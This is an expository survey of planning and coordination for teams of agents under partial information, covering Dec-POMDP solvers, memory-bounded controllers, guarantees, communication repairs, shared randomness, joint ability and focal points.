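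*ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) notes that the occupancy state reduces to an ordinary belief over states when all actions and observations are public, because no private histories remain. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) proves that a distribution over states is also enough for teams that share nothing in Dec-MDPs where no agent's actions affect another agent's observations or part of the state. Two robots on separate tracks could fit this description, even if their reward depends on both positions. Each robot would then need only its own current state to act optimally.

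### Searching with an optimistic estimate

A program can often find the optimum without examining most of the joint strategies. *A\** is a classic search method that uses optimistic estimates to decide where to look, and *MAA* (2012), first published in 2005, adapts it to teams. The program builds joint strategies one step at a time and keeps the unfinished ones in a queue. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* describes how it ranks them:

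estimated value = expected reward over the steps already planned + an estimate for the remaining steps that is never too low.

The program repeatedly takes the entry with the highest estimate from the queue and extends it in every possible way. When a complete joint strategy reaches the front of the queue, it is optimal, because the optimistic estimates for all other entries are no higher.

A simple optimistic estimate assumes that the agents will be able to see the state from now on. In the tiger problem, they could then earn 20 at every remaining step. With horizon 3, the nine possible first moves have these estimates:

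| First move | Expected reward | Estimate for two more steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both listen | −2 | 40 | 38 |
| both open the same door (2 ways) | −15 | 40 | 25 |
| one listens, the other opens a door (4 ways) | −46 | 40 | −6 |
| they open different doors (2 ways) | −100 | 40 | −60 |

The optimum is 5.19, so the program never extends the six first moves with negative totals. This eliminates two thirds of the 4.8 million joint strategies. The program must extend the two moves in which both agents open the same door, because their total of 25 is above 5.19. After either move, the agents know nothing about the tiger's new position, so their best second step is to listen. The estimate then falls to −15 − 2 + 20 = 3, which is below 5.19, so the program abandons these branches too.

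Assuming that the agents will share everything they hear but will not see the tiger gives a tighter estimate, which eliminates more strategies but takes longer to compute. Extending a strategy also takes a lot of computation, since there are 6,561 pairs of rules that could be added at the third step of the tiger problem. Koops and colleagues' programs instead fix one agent's action after one history at a time. The search then has more stages, but each has only three options.

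For long horizons, Koops and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the optimal value instead of finding it exactly. One program searches for good joint strategies in which agents remember only their last few observations, discarding unpromising candidates from its queue. The value of any strategy it finds is a lower bound. Another program computes an upper bound by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps.

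| Problem | Horizon | Best strategy from their search | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 50 | 81.0 | 101.3 |
| tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 |
| box pushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 |
| Mars rovers | 50 | 122.6 | 132.8 |

For box pushing, the strategy is within 1% of the optimum. For the tiger problem, the gap is about 20%, which could mean either that the strategy is poor or that the bound is loose. For the Mars rovers, an older solver based on occupancy states, FB-HSVI, found a better strategy, worth 128.9.

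### Limiting memory instead of the horizon

At horizon 50, a policy tree for the tiger problem has over a quadrillion nodes, far too many to store. A *finite-state controller*, the machine that runs a finite-memory strategy, can be much smaller. If its action depends only on its memory state, a deterministic controller with m memory states needs an action for each of them and a next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation. With a fixed initial state, the number of such controllers is

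|A|ᵐ · m^(m·|O|).

In the tiger problem, each agent has 144 possible controllers with two memory states, 19,683 with three and about 5.3 million with four. The count doesn't depend on the horizon, so a program can search for controllers that run indefinitely. The best controller of a given size may be worse than the best strategy overall, and no algorithm can determine in every case how much memory a team would need.

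Small controllers can still do well. In the tiger problem, the agents can repeat the best three-step strategy and forget what they heard after each round. Six memory states are enough: start, heard left, heard right, left twice, right twice, and one of each. Over 100 steps, the pair completes 33 rounds and listens once more, earning 33 × 5.19 − 2, or about 169.3. The best joint strategy that Koops and colleagues found for this horizon earns only 1.6 more.

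*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration* (April 2026) searches among strategies with a fixed number of memory states. Its algorithm, RS-CPI, improves one agent's strategy at a time while keeping the others fixed. No update lowers the value, so the algorithm converges, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. The result is a local optimum, meaning that changing a single agent's rule at a single step cannot improve it.

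The danger is getting stuck at a poor one. The paper illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose a or b:

| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 chooses b | −10 | 6 |

Suppose both start by choosing a with probability 0.9. For agent 1, choosing a has an expected reward of 0.8 and choosing b has −8.4, so ordinary improvement leads both agents to a and a reward of 2. RS-CPI begins by giving extra weight to high rewards. It replaces the expected reward of X with

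(1/λ) · log E[e^(λX)],

where a larger λ means more weight on the best outcomes. With λ = 1, choosing a is worth 1.9 to agent 1 and choosing b is worth 3.7. Agent 1 switches to b, agent 2 follows, and they reach the reward of 6. The algorithm then lowers λ to zero, so that it finishes by improving the ordinary expected reward.

RS-CPI also mixes each new strategy with the old one. Without this, the strategies become deterministic after one round of changes, so some situations never arise again and the algorithm can't improve what the agents do in them. On box pushing with horizon 100 and two memory states, RS-CPI reached 2,352, while versions without one or both of these techniques reached at most 771.

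The tiger problem was harder for it. These are the best values from five random starts:

| Memory states per agent | Horizon 20 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −31.77 | −80.90 | −123.01 |
| 2 | 27.63 | 54.11 | 120.30 |
| 3 | 31.58 | 71.64 | 145.14 |
| 4 | 30.69 | 69.71 | 152.04 |

An agent with four memory states can do anything it could do with three, so the drop from 31.58 to 30.69 must come from the search. Limited memory also accounts for little of the shortfall at horizon 100. RS-CPI lets the agent's rules change with time and depend on the current observation as well as the memory state. With such rules, two memory states are enough to repeat the three-step strategy, because the agent can store the first sound and combine it with the second when it arrives. Repeating that strategy would earn 169.3, whereas RS-CPI found a strategy worth 120.3.

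Large problems don't always require more memory. In box pushing, each agent can sense what is directly in front of it. Both move forward until they see each other, turn towards the large box, and push when they see it. They can choose each action from what they see and the clock. A team with one memory state per agent earned 2,229 at horizon 100, and four memory states raised this only to 2,421.

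### Larger problems with predictable dynamics

*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) restricts the model instead of the strategies. In the problems it covers, first described in August 2025, only the initial state is uncertain. Given that state, the agents' joint actions determine what happens and what each agent observes. In one example, agents cross a road network in which some roads may be blocked, and an agent learns whether a road is open when it reaches either end.

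The IDPP program fixes every agent's controller except one. It can treat the fixed agents as part of the environment because their behaviour is already known. The remaining agent then has a single-agent problem in which the set of possible states can only shrink as the agent observes more, and fast specialised solvers exist for such problems. IDPP repeats this for each agent in turn until the value stops improving.

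The largest road network had two agents, over 10 million states and 16,384 possible combinations of blocked roads. IDPP found a joint strategy with a value of 873 in about 28 minutes, while the best competing planner took 69 minutes to find one with a value of 531. Exact multi-agent A\* ran out of memory at horizon 10 on the smallest network, which had about 2,600 states.

IDPP searches for a Nash equilibrium. For a team with a shared reward, this is a person-by-person optimum, meaning that no agent can raise the reward by changing only its own strategy. It is only a local optimum, since changing several agents' strategies together might still raise the reward. On the smallest network, IDPP found a joint strategy worth 913, but an older method found one worth 918, so IDPP's result was not optimal.

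### Bounds for goals that compare agents

Some goals concern the order in which agents do things, such as "both robots reach the target, and robot 1 gets there first". *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues, 2025) expresses such goals as *hyperproperties*, requirements on several runs of a system at once. The designer describes how one agent moves and writes a formula that relates the runs of different agents. Each agent sees its own position but not the others'.

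The program PHSynt first computes the best strategy for a single controller that sees every agent's position. This strategy's probability of success is an upper bound, since agents with less information can't do better. If each agent's action depends only on its own position, PHSynt can split the strategy into one for each agent, and the result is optimal. Otherwise, some agent goes, say, north or east from the same position, depending on where the others are. PHSynt then divides the search into three cases: the agent always goes north there, always goes east, or does something else. It repeats the process in each case and drops cases whose upper bound is no better than the best strategy found so far.

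If the search finishes, the result is the best memoryless joint strategy. If it reaches the one-hour limit, the result is the best strategy found so far, together with the upper bound. Both happened on a 19 × 11 grid:

| Task for two agents | Memory | Search finished? | Best probability found | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach the target in the right order | none | yes, in 19 seconds | 0.57 | 0.61 |
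| meet at the target | none | no | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| meet at the target | one bit | no | 0.56 | 0.57 |

In the meeting task, agents can't wait at the target, so timing matters. One bit of memory lets an agent take a detour, and the result is so close to the bound that a longer search could barely improve it.

### Reading a score as a guarantee

A strategy with an optimal score isn't necessarily safe. Under the best three-step strategy for the tiger problem, at least one agent opens the tiger's door about 4.4% of the time. Agents that only listen never open it, but they score −6 instead of 5.19. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to choose rewards that measure only success.

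The simplest choice is a reward of 1 when the team first reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The expected total is then the probability of success within the horizon. A value of 0.99 guarantees nothing: a team that succeeds with probability 0.99 on each of 100 independent attempts has only a 37% chance of succeeding every time. For a fixed horizon, a solver's results have the following meaning:

| Result | What it proves |
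|---|---|
| a joint strategy has value exactly 1 | it succeeds with probability 1 |
| the exact optimum is below 1 | no joint strategy is guaranteed to succeed within this horizon |
| an upper bound is below 1 | the same |
| the exact optimum for a given memory size is below 1 | no joint strategy with that much memory is guaranteed to succeed within this horizon |
| a local optimum or the best strategy found is below 1 | nothing about other joint strategies |

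When the number of steps is unlimited, success with probability 1 is still weaker than success on every outcome, as in the example of the robots with the shared coin. With a fixed horizon, the two are equivalent within the model, but they can differ in practice if the designer gave an event probability 0 because it seemed too rare to matter.

Rounding can hide failures too. A solver that prints 1.00 may have found a strategy worth 0.998, and the published FB-HSVI results allow an error of 0.01. Simulation can also miss rare failures. You et al. evaluate each joint strategy on 100,000 simulated runs, which is plenty for estimating an average. But if a strategy fails once in a million runs, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 runs will include no failure.

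A strategy that is certain to succeed can still score below 1, because many solvers *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. A team that is certain to reach the goal after five steps then scores 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Pontiggia and colleagues represent discounting by giving every action a small chance of sending the agent to a trap, so even a strategy that would always succeed without the traps scores below 1.

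To check whether a finished joint strategy always reaches the goal, the designer can ignore the probabilities and have a program follow every transition the model allows, looking for a play that misses the goal. This is much easier than finding the strategy, because the agents' actions are now fixed. If two controllers have four memory states each, the program has to examine at most 16 combinations of memory states for each state of the world. When only the initial state is uncertain, the check needs just one run from each initial state to cover every possible play. For the largest road network, that would take 16,384 runs, less than a fifth as many as the random simulation.

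## What to change when no joint strategy exists

If no joint strategy is guaranteed to reach the goal, the designer has to change the problem. Two easier versions of the game help show what to change. In the first, a single agent receives everything the agents observe and chooses all their actions. The ordinary subset construction solves this version. If even this agent can't win, letting the agents send messages or see each other's actions won't help, because that only shares information the team already has. In the second version, the single agent sees the exact state. If it still can't win, better sensors won't help either, and the designer has to change the goal or what the agents can do.

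In the one-step lamp problem, robot 1 sees the lamp, robot 2 does not, and both have to press the button that matches the lamp's colour. A single agent with robot 1's view could press the right button for both robots, so the team has the information it needs, but robot 2 does not.

### Repairs to the lamp problem

| Change | Guaranteed joint strategy? |
|---|---|
| robot 1 gets a better sensor | no |
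| robot 2 gets a sensor that always shows the colour | yes, both copy the lamp |
| robot 2 gets a sensor that is right 95 times in 100 | no |
| robot 2 sees robot 1's press, but both press at once | no |
| robot 2 sees robot 1's press and then presses | yes, robot 2 copies robot 1 |
| the robots share a clock | no |
| the robots may press at different times, unseen | no |
| robot 1 sends a message that always arrives before robot 2 presses | yes, robot 2 follows the message |
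| the same message can get lost | no |
| the robots share random numbers | no |

The changes that work all ensure that something that depends on the colour reaches robot 2 before it presses.

A better sensor helps when an agent has to act differently in states that look alike to it. The designer can model the sensor by splitting one of the agent's blocks and solving the game again, so they can try every possible split before buying hardware. A split never removes a guaranteed joint strategy, because the agent can ignore the extra detail. But it can make the search harder. If the less-informed agent gets a sensor whose readings the better-informed one can't see, the agents can no longer be ranked from best to worst informed, and the problem may become undecidable.

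**Visible actions** help when one agent needs to learn what another has seen or done. The designer adds them to the model in the same way as a signal that was left out. They often slow the agents down, because one has to wait for another, as robot 2 waits for robot 1 in the two-step lamp game. Visible actions can also make planning easier. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (Sudhakara and Nayyar, 2023) discusses a model in which everyone sees all past actions and each agent has a private state. If the agents may use different strategies, each can ignore its past private states without loss of performance.

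**A shared clock** helps agents that don't know when to act, such as robot 1 in the game where the cup has to be turned. To test this repair, the designer adds the step number to the state and lets every agent observe it, which multiplies the number of states by at most the number of steps. In this model the clocks agree exactly, so the designer still has to check that the task tolerates the difference between the real clocks.

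The designer can change the goal to **allow delay**, so that agents no longer need common knowledge at the moment they act. In the model, the transition that punishes an agent for acting alone is replaced with a state in which the team waits for the others. Users then have to accept a period when only part of the work is done. Allowing delay doesn't help in the lamp problem, because robot 2 could press an hour late and still not know the colour.

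The goal must allow a range of times. Requiring robot 2 to press exactly five seconds after robot 1 doesn't avoid the problem. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (2012) finds that tasks in which agents act at fixed time differences correspond to a generalised form of common knowledge. Acting simultaneously is the special case in which all the differences are zero.

One option is to let the agents send a few messages, which are ordinary actions and observations in the model and use time, energy or bandwidth. In the lamp example, one bit from robot 1 to robot 2 is enough. Robot 1 chooses a message and a button for each colour, so it has 16 strategies. Robot 2 chooses a button for each message, so it has 4. Of the 64 joint strategies, 2 win, one for each way of assigning the two messages to the two colours.

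If the message can get lost, robot 2 sometimes has to guess. With a loss probability of 0.1 and equally likely colours, the team succeeds with probability 0.95. Robot 1 can do equally well with half as many messages by sending one only when the lamp is green. Robot 2 assumes the lamp is red if no message arrives. It is wrong only if the lamp is green and the message gets lost, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In longer games, unreliable links can make it undecidable whether a joint strategy exists.

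### Why shared random numbers don't create a guarantee

Random numbers cannot produce a guarantee when no deterministic joint strategy does. Suppose the agents all receive the same random number r and use it to choose their actions. Each value of r gives a deterministic joint strategy σᵣ. If the team wins for every value of r, whatever Nature does, then every σᵣ is already a guaranteed joint strategy, and the designer could pick one value in advance and write it into the instructions. The lamp problem has no winning deterministic joint strategy, so random numbers cannot guarantee a win there. The same argument applies to numbers that each agent draws privately.

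When Nature's probabilities are known, shared random numbers can't raise the best expected reward either. The averaging argument is the same as for an agent that flips its own coin. *Entanglement improves classical control* (2013) applies it to a two-agent control problem. Meshram (2021) proves the result in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* for teams whose members each act once, provided the random numbers are independent of the environment. Signals that depend on the environment can help, but they are in effect an extra sensor.

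*The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022) shows that some teams could do better with stronger correlations than shared random numbers allow, even if these correlations carry no signal between the agents. Such correlations wouldn't solve the lamp problem, because without a signal robot 2 presses red with the same probability for both colours. The team therefore still can't succeed with probability above 1/2 in the worst case.

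The robots at the sliding door benefited from a shared coin only because the environment responded to their strategy without seeing the coin. With any fixed sequence of tosses, the robots would lose to an environment that knew the sequence, so the coin still didn't guarantee a win.

### Where random numbers do help

Shared random numbers can make up for a lack of memory. In an example from *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, two agents each choose A or B at every step, and the right choice depends on a state that neither can see. The team earns R if both choose correctly and loses R otherwise. A correct joint choice also changes the state, so the right choice alternates between A and B.

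| What the agents have | Strategy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| no memory, separate coins | each tosses its own coin | −R/2 |
| no memory, a shared coin | both choose A or both choose B | 0 |
| two memory states, no coin | both alternate between A and B | R |

This is consistent with the averaging argument, because for a fixed sequence of coin tosses the agents follow a deterministic strategy that can change from step to step. An agent without memory or a clock can't follow such a strategy by itself. The paper proves that, from a given initial state, some larger set of finite controllers always does at least as well without the shared coin, but it leaves open how much extra memory they need.

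How much a shared coin helps also depends on the planner. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) tests two planners on a problem in which two agents share a channel and their messages collide if both send at once. With one memory state per agent, the coin raised the older planner's average result from 4.69 to 6.29. The newer planner reached 9.1 with or without the coin. The coin did help the newer planner on the tiger problem and on a problem with can-collecting robots, but in the robot problem the benefit disappeared as memory grew.

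Random numbers also help when all agents must run the same program. Sudhakara and Nayyar give the example of a self-driving car company that uses one control algorithm in all its cars. In their simplest problem, two agents each choose between two actions and receive a penalty of 1 if their choices match. If they run the same deterministic program, their choices always match. If each agent instead independently chooses action 1 with probability p, the expected penalty is p² + (1 − p)², which has a minimum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. The designer could reduce the penalty to 0 by giving the agents different programs.

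To choose different actions, two identical programs need different random numbers, and each has to know how its number compares with the other's. Giving both the same number wouldn't help, because they would still act alike. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) have each agent draw a number and broadcast it, then use the resulting ranking to make identical neural networks behave differently. On the same choose-different-actions problem, their method succeeded every time, while deterministic programs succeeded about half the time. This repair also requires communication, since the agents have to exchange a round of messages.

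### Choosing who may talk

Sometimes the members of a team can communicate, but not all at once. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (Soudijani and Dimitrova, 2025) considers N agents of which only K may exchange detailed information at each step. Each agent's state has a public part, such as the region it is in, and a private part, such as its exact position. The public parts are always available to all agents.

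The designer computes two policies together. The *communication policy* selects which K agents talk, based on the public information, and the *action policy* specifies what all the agents do. The agents that talk share their exact states and choose their actions together. Each of the others guesses the private states it can't see by simulating its teammates' moves, then acts as if its guesses were correct.

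The method first computes the best probability of reaching the goal safely if everyone can talk. Among the action policies that achieve this probability, it then looks for one that needs as little communication as possible beyond what the communication policy allows. It measures the excess by a cost D, based on how strongly the agents' behaviour depends on agents they can't talk to. Soudijani and Dimitrova prove that

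success with full communication − success with restricted communication ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)).

If D is 0, the restriction does no harm. But the bound weakens quickly as D grows. It allows a loss of up to 0.10 when D is 0.01, and up to 0.31 when D is 0.1. The program minimises an upper bound on D because D itself is too hard to compute.

They tested the method on four problems in which three robots have to reach their targets without colliding and only two may talk at a time:

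| Problem | Success probability with full communication | Policies with zero cost? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| navigation | 0.99 | yes | up to three hours |
| intersection | 1 | yes | about an hour |
| hallway | 1 | yes | a few minutes |
| crowded intersection with unreliable movement | 0.958 | no | about an hour |

In the navigation problem, the same two robots always talk, while in the hallway the pair changes with the robots' regions. At the crowded intersection, all three robots need to talk to reach a success probability of 0.958. When the researchers required only 0.92, the program found policies with zero cost, so the team could communicate less by accepting a slightly lower chance of success.

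On the simpler intersection, they compared their method with an earlier one that minimises all dependence between the robots, regardless of which robots may talk. The earlier method's strategy had less total dependence (0.591, compared with 0.693 for theirs), but it required all three robots to coordinate at the second step. Their strategy complies with the restriction because robots depend on each other only when they can talk to each other.

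The method is limited to a fixed K and policies without memory, and it takes up to three hours with only three robots. A designer can still solve the model for each K from 0 to N to find out how many agents need to communicate.

### When communication comes and goes

In other teams, the chance to communicate depends on what the agents do, for example when radio works only in certain places. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, model this by adding to a Dec-POMDP a probability distribution over how long each agent must wait until it can next communicate. The distribution can depend on the state and on the agents' actions. Connected agents share their whole histories of actions and observations, and a common policy chooses their actions. Each disconnected agent acts on what it remembers, including anything it learned while connected.

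This *semi-decentralised* model (SDec-POMDP) is an ordinary Dec-POMDP if the agents are never connected, while agents that are always connected act like a single agent with all the team's observations. The model can also represent delayed messages and messages that carry a penalty. Deciding whether some joint strategy reaches a given value is NEXP-complete, as it is for a Dec-POMDP.

Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be red or green, and there is a 0.75 probability that the robots are connected before they press. They succeed with probability 0.5 if they are never connected, 1 if they always are, and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 in this semi-decentralised case. A guarantee would require a joint strategy that also works when the connection fails.

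The search algorithm RS-SDA\* extends multi-agent A\* to strategies that use rules based on each agent's own history when it is disconnected and rules based on the shared history when the agents are connected. It estimates the value of an unfinished strategy by weighting the two cases by their probabilities. Al-Husseini and colleagues argue that these estimates are never too low, so the search still finds an optimal joint strategy.

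They ran the algorithm on several standard problems and on a new one, in which an aircraft and a ship have to meet to pick up a patient and again to deliver the patient to a hospital. The last column gives the share of the benefit of full communication that partial communication achieves:

| Problem | Horizon | No communication | Partial | Full | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 43% |
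| firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| box pushing | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 100% |
| Mars rovers, links near drilling sites | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | over 99% |
| Mars rovers, links near survey sites | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
| medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

In the tiger problem, the value more than doubles if the agents have a 75% chance of sharing their histories whenever both listen. Full communication would nearly double it again. In the firefighting problem, even full communication adds only 0.09 to the value, so a radio would not be worth adding.

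The Mars results show that the benefit of a communication link can depend on its location. Both rovers have to drill at the same time, but one rover can survey a site alone. At horizon 6, links near the drilling sites provide almost all the benefit of full communication, and links near the survey sites provide none.

The deadline can also determine whether communication helps. In the evacuation problem, the team earns 5 for the pickup and 12 for the delivery, and loses 0.3 per step. At horizon 6, the value is about 3.2 however much the agents communicate, which is the value of a pickup alone (5 − 6 × 0.3 = 3.2). At horizon 7, there is time for a delivery if the agents coordinate well, and partial communication nearly doubles the value. A designer who tested only horizon 6 would miss this benefit.

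Partial communication can also make the search faster. For the tiger problem at horizon 10, it cut the search time from 271 seconds to less than one, because the program can merge shared histories that lead to the same belief about the tiger. But partial communication can also slow the search or make it use too much memory. Links near the survey sites increased the search time from 4 seconds to 143, and for the evacuation problem at horizon 8, the search ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory.

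## Agents that must coordinate without an agreed plan

So far, a designer has chosen every agent's strategy. In this section, each agent has to choose its own. In the matching version of the lamp game, two joint strategies win, "both press red" and "both press green", but if each robot picks a colour at random, they match only half the time.

Both robots know that a winning joint strategy exists, but neither can work out which one the other will follow, and better sensors wouldn't help. A team can also have a winning joint strategy without knowing that it does. A designer can therefore conclude little from a proof that such a strategy exists if the agents make their own choices.

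### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing which plan

In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber standing in front of a safe. The code is 23087, and entering a wrong one will lock the robber in the vault. The robber could carry out the strategy "type 23087" and knows that some strategy of this kind opens the safe, but doesn't know which one.

The difference lies in the order of two conditions. Let P(s) be the agent's knowledge state in state s.

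- The agent knows that a winning strategy exists if, for every state in P(s), some strategy wins from that state.
- The agent has *constructive knowledge* of how to win if a single strategy wins from every state in P(s).

The states from which a team's plan must win depend on how the members find the plan. If they can pool their information first, the plan has to win only from the states that all of them consider possible. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company with two marketing experts, one who can recognise an oligopoly and one who can recognise a bad economy. When the market suits small firms, neither expert can tell this alone, but together they can rule out the other two conditions and advise the company.

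Jamroga and Ågotnes suggest that if the members of a team can't talk, it should be common knowledge among them that their plan wins. In their card game, robots a and b each get one card from a deck of ace, king and queen. Robot a may swap its card for the third one. At the same moment, robot b may change the rules so that a queen beats an ace. The team wins if a ends up with the better card. Suppose a has the ace and b has the queen. Both know that they win if a keeps its card and b leaves the rules alone, because a knows it has the best card and b knows it has the worst. But b considers it possible that a has the king, and if a had the king, a would consider it possible that b has the ace. The plan fails when a has the king and b has the ace, so it isn't common knowledge that the plan wins.

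The matching game meets even this condition, because it is common knowledge that "both press red" wins and that "both press green" wins. Constructive knowledge requires a plan that the agents can identify as winning, but it doesn't determine which one they will follow when there are two.

### Joint ability

Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, define a condition under which a team can be sure of reaching its goal without an agreed plan. Each agent starts with all its strategies and discards some in rounds. It discards strategy A if it has a strategy B that, as far as it knows, succeeds with every combination of the other agents' remaining strategies that A succeeds with, and with at least one more. The team has *joint ability* if every combination of the strategies left at the end reaches the goal, so the agents don't need to know which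 of these strategies the others will choose.

Three of their examples translate into the two-step lamp game in which robot 2 sees robot 1's press before making its own. Each goal is easier than the one before, because anything that achieves the earlier goal also achieves the later one.

| The team wins if | Winning joint strategies, out of 16 | Left after elimination | Joint ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
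| both robots press the lamp's colour | 1 | 1 | yes |
| robot 2 presses the lamp's colour | 2 | 16 | no |
| robot 2 presses the lamp's colour, or robot 1 presses green under a green lamp | 5 | 1 | yes |

For the hardest goal, robot 1 discards every strategy except copying the lamp, because a wrong press always loses. Robot 2 discards every strategy except copying robot 1, because only that strategy wins whenever robot 1 has pressed correctly. The robots win when they follow the two remaining strategies.

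When only robot 2's press matters, robot 1 can send the colour in either of two codes. Each button robot 1 might press works with some of robot 2's strategies and fails with others, so robot 1 can't discard either button. Robot 2 can't discard any of its strategies for the same reason. The team therefore loses its joint ability even though the goal is easier, because 14 of the 16 remaining joint strategies fail.

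The easiest goal restores coordination. Robot 1 can now win alone under a green lamp by pressing green, so it discards red there. Robot 2 narrows its choice to "always red" and "the opposite of robot 1's press". In the second round, robot 2 settles on always pressing red, because robot 1 will press red only if the lamp is red, and answering red with green can then only lose. Robot 1 settles on always pressing green, because both strategies robot 2 had left after the first round answer green with red. The team wins under either colour.

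*The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (Hawke, 2017) uses a weaker form of elimination, in which agents rule out only actions that are certain to fail. Under this rule, the team also has joint ability for "both press red" but not for the easier goal "both press the same button". The same problem appears in Hawke's version of the two generals, who share a goal and know where the other army is but have no agreed time of attack. They can't guarantee victory because attacking together at any time would win, so neither general can rule out any of the times.

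Liu, Liang and Liu, in *Epistemic JAADL* (2023), prove a quick test for this kind of failure. A team has no joint ability if no agent can win alone and no agent believes that one of its strategies is better than another, in the sense used for elimination, because then no agent can discard a strategy. The matching game meets both conditions, since red is the better choice if the other robot presses red, and green if it presses green.

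Their logic also covers agents with false beliefs. In one example, two robots can push a carriage in opposite directions around a loop with three positions, and the carriage stays put if both push. The carriage starts at position 0, and the team wants it at position 1 after one step. If both robots know where the carriage is, one round of elimination is enough to find that robot 1 should push and robot 2 should wait. But if robot 1 believes the carriage is at position 2, it decides to wait, because from there robot 2's push would bring the carriage to position 1. The team then fails whatever robot 2 does.

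Elimination assumes only that agents avoid strategies they know to be worse. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, look for further principles that any rational player should follow in games where all players win or lose together. They observe that such principles are hard to separate from conventions. The rule "choose the first button on the list" would solve the matching game, but only if all the agents expect one another to use it.

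A designer can also restore joint ability by imposing norms, without giving the agents complete strategies. *A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities of Structured Strategies with Bounded Complexity* (Jin, Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives two algorithms for finding such norms. In the matching game, a norm that forbids the green button would be enough.

### Knowing a teammate's strategy

An agent can also coordinate if it knows what its teammate will do. In the matching game, only one robot needs this knowledge. If robot 2 knows that robot 1 always presses red, robot 2 presses red too. A central designer gains nothing by telling agents one another's strategies, because each agent's instructions can already take the other agents' strategies into account, but agents that choose for themselves may need this knowledge.

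Sierra Miranda and Studer record such knowledge as sequences of agents. The sequence *ba* means that b knows a's strategy, and *aba* means that a knows that b knows it. In the Hanabi tactic where a's hint to c tells b something about b's own card, b must know a's strategy to draw the right conclusion, and a must know that b knows it to rely on b doing so. Common knowledge of a strategy requires infinitely many sequences, one for each chain of "knows that". A program can always check a statement that doesn't mention common knowledge, because a statement with k nested uses of "knows" requires only the sequences of up to k + 2 agents.

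The logic assumes this knowledge and doesn't explain how the players got it. The Hanabi example also assumes the players share a convention about which of several playable cards to play first. Strangers would have neither the convention nor knowledge of each other's strategies.

### Identical agents and different roles

Copies of the same program start with some knowledge of each other's strategies. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) connects this to *superrationality*, the idea that an agent can examine its own reasoning to predict a partner that reasons in exactly the same way. In the matching game, two identical deterministic robots with the same observations always press the same button, whatever program they run.

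The same fact prevents them from taking different roles, as it did for the identical programs that had to choose different actions. If the environment also treats them alike, they next observe the same thing and make the same choice. By induction, they always act identically, however long they run and however well they reason.

Random choices help a little. If n agents each pick one of n roles at random, there are nⁿ equally likely outcomes, and in n! of them every role has exactly one agent. The probability of success is therefore n!/nⁿ:

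| Agents and roles | Probability that they fill every role |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.036% |

Agents are less likely to fill every role if they all favour the same roles. If each of n agents independently picks role i with probability pᵢ, they fill all n roles with probability n! · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ. The probabilities add up to 1, so this product is largest when they are all equal.

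The agents need a reliable difference between them, such as a serial number, a starting position or a label like "player 1". A shared program can then contain the rule "agent i takes role i", which fills every role every time. Agents with different programs also have labels, but they may not share a rule for using them, since n labels can be assigned to n roles in n! ways.

### Partners that have never met

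Agents that train together can develop a code that nobody else uses. Research on *zero-shot coordination* aims to build agents that can work with partners they have never seen. Hu and colleagues presented an early method, Other-Play, in 2020. According to Sinishaw and colleagues, it concerns what coordination remains possible when partners may differ in their conventions or in how they label the options.

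Suppose two agents each press one of five buttons and earn a reward only if they press the same one. The reward is 10 for four of the buttons and 9 for the fifth. Agents that have practised together can settle on one of the four and earn 10 each time. But a stranger may have settled on a different one, and if the labels are unreliable, nothing distinguishes the four. Two agents that each pick one of the four at random match a quarter of the time and earn 2.5 on average, whereas they always earn 9 if both press the fifth.

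Researchers later studied zero-shot coordination in Hanabi, where players have to interpret hints from unfamiliar partners. Language models have since provided a different test, because they may have to coordinate without any joint training for the task. The question is whether their training on similar text gives them enough in common to do so.

### Options that stand out

People often coordinate without any rule by choosing an option that stands out to everyone, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*. For example, two people trying to name the same number from 1 to 100 often converge on 1, 50 or 100, even though only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match.

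*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* uses four properties that make an option stand out: being the only one with some feature, being the only one without it, being in the centre, and being the largest or smallest. The mathematical part of the paper groups together options that a symmetry makes interchangeable. For example, mirroring left, middle and right swaps left with right but leaves middle in place, so middle has no counterpart. Agents can agree on the one option without a counterpart even if they disagree about almost everything else. If several options have no counterpart, the agents must also agree on which stands out most.

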